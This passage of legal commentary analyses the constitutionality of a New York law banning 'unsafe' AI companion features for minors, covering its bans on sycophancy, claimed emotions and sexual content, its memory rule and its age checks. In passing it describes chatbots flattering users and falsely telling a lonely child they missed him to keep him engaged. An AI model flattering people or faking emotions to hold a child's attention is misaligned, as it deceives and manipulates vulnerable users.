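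The law bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, whether or not the company markets it as a companion. Customer service software is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. Megan might not be exempt, given the chat about babies and winter breakdowns.

The statute defines nine of its twelve items by the outputs the chatbot generates, although it calls all twelve design features and Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* describes the bill as "design-based". A judge who follows *Chiles* will look at what each item actually restricts, which varies a good deal.

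New York's law bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", without defining either word. A chatbot may apparently tell a girl that her poem is dull but takes a risk if it calls the poem wonderful. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a rule against registering trademarks that disparage people, because it discriminated by viewpoint. New York's rule looks like the reverse, since it restricts praise instead of disparagement. The danger of viewpoint discrimination is greater when the subject is politics, because an official could call a chatbot sycophantic for agreeing with a teenager who dislikes the governor.

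Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes an analyst, Justine Gluck, who wonders "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that the governor's summary of the law didn't mention flattery.

As written, this ban on sycophancy mostly targets ideas. The state could turn it into something closer to a design rule by defining sycophancy as changing an assessment based on what the user wants to hear. A tester could submit the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the answers. Under this definition, the chatbot could praise any poem, as long as it gave the same assessment whoever the author was said to be.

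**Claimed emotions.** The law also bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or "experiences human emotions". If a chatbot tells a lonely boy that it missed him, the state can reasonably argue that this deceived him. Under *Alvarez*, a state can't punish every false statement, but when a company's product makes a false statement to a child to keep him using it, that is closer to fraud than Alvarez's false claim to have received a medal.

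The deception argument fails for fiction, and the law expressly includes fictional characters. A class that asks a chatbot to play Juliet wants the character to express love and isn't misled when it does. *Brown* protects stories for children even when adults dislike them. Supporters also want to do more than prevent false beliefs. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that helped develop the bill, describes the target as simulated companionship. Children can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is, so a ban on deceiving them wouldn't achieve that aim. New York would have to show that the attachment itself does serious harm and that a narrower rule, perhaps with an exception for role-play, wouldn't be enough.

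**Sexual content.** This ban openly restricts content, but it is the one New York has the best chance of defending. Under *Paxton*, a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and may check ages to do so. The drafting could still be a problem because the law doesn't use the usual test, which exempts work with serious value for minors. It borrows its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal child pornography statute. Congress wrote that definition for pictures, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot's text. It might cover an explicit passage from a serious novel, which a sixteen-year-old may have a right to read. A court could avoid much of this problem by reading the ban narrowly.

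The memory rule, by contrast, concerns design. A chatbot may not use personal or health information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This limits the chatbot's ability to build a relationship with the minor, and it fits the hint in *Sorrell* about privacy laws. Read literally, though, the rule would also stop a chatbot from considering that a child had mentioned suicide the day before.

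Adults may have the strongest listener claim against the law. A company must check a user's age before offering any of the twelve features, and it can't simply accept an adult's word. A woman who wants a chatbot to play a sea captain who suggests that he is alive would have to prove her age. *Paxton* supports requiring that proof for pornography, but it gives much less support for requiring it for a sea story or a compliment, because minors ordinarily have a right to hear those too. The law lets a court strike down one provision and keep the rest, so New York could lose the ban on flattery and keep the one on sexual content.
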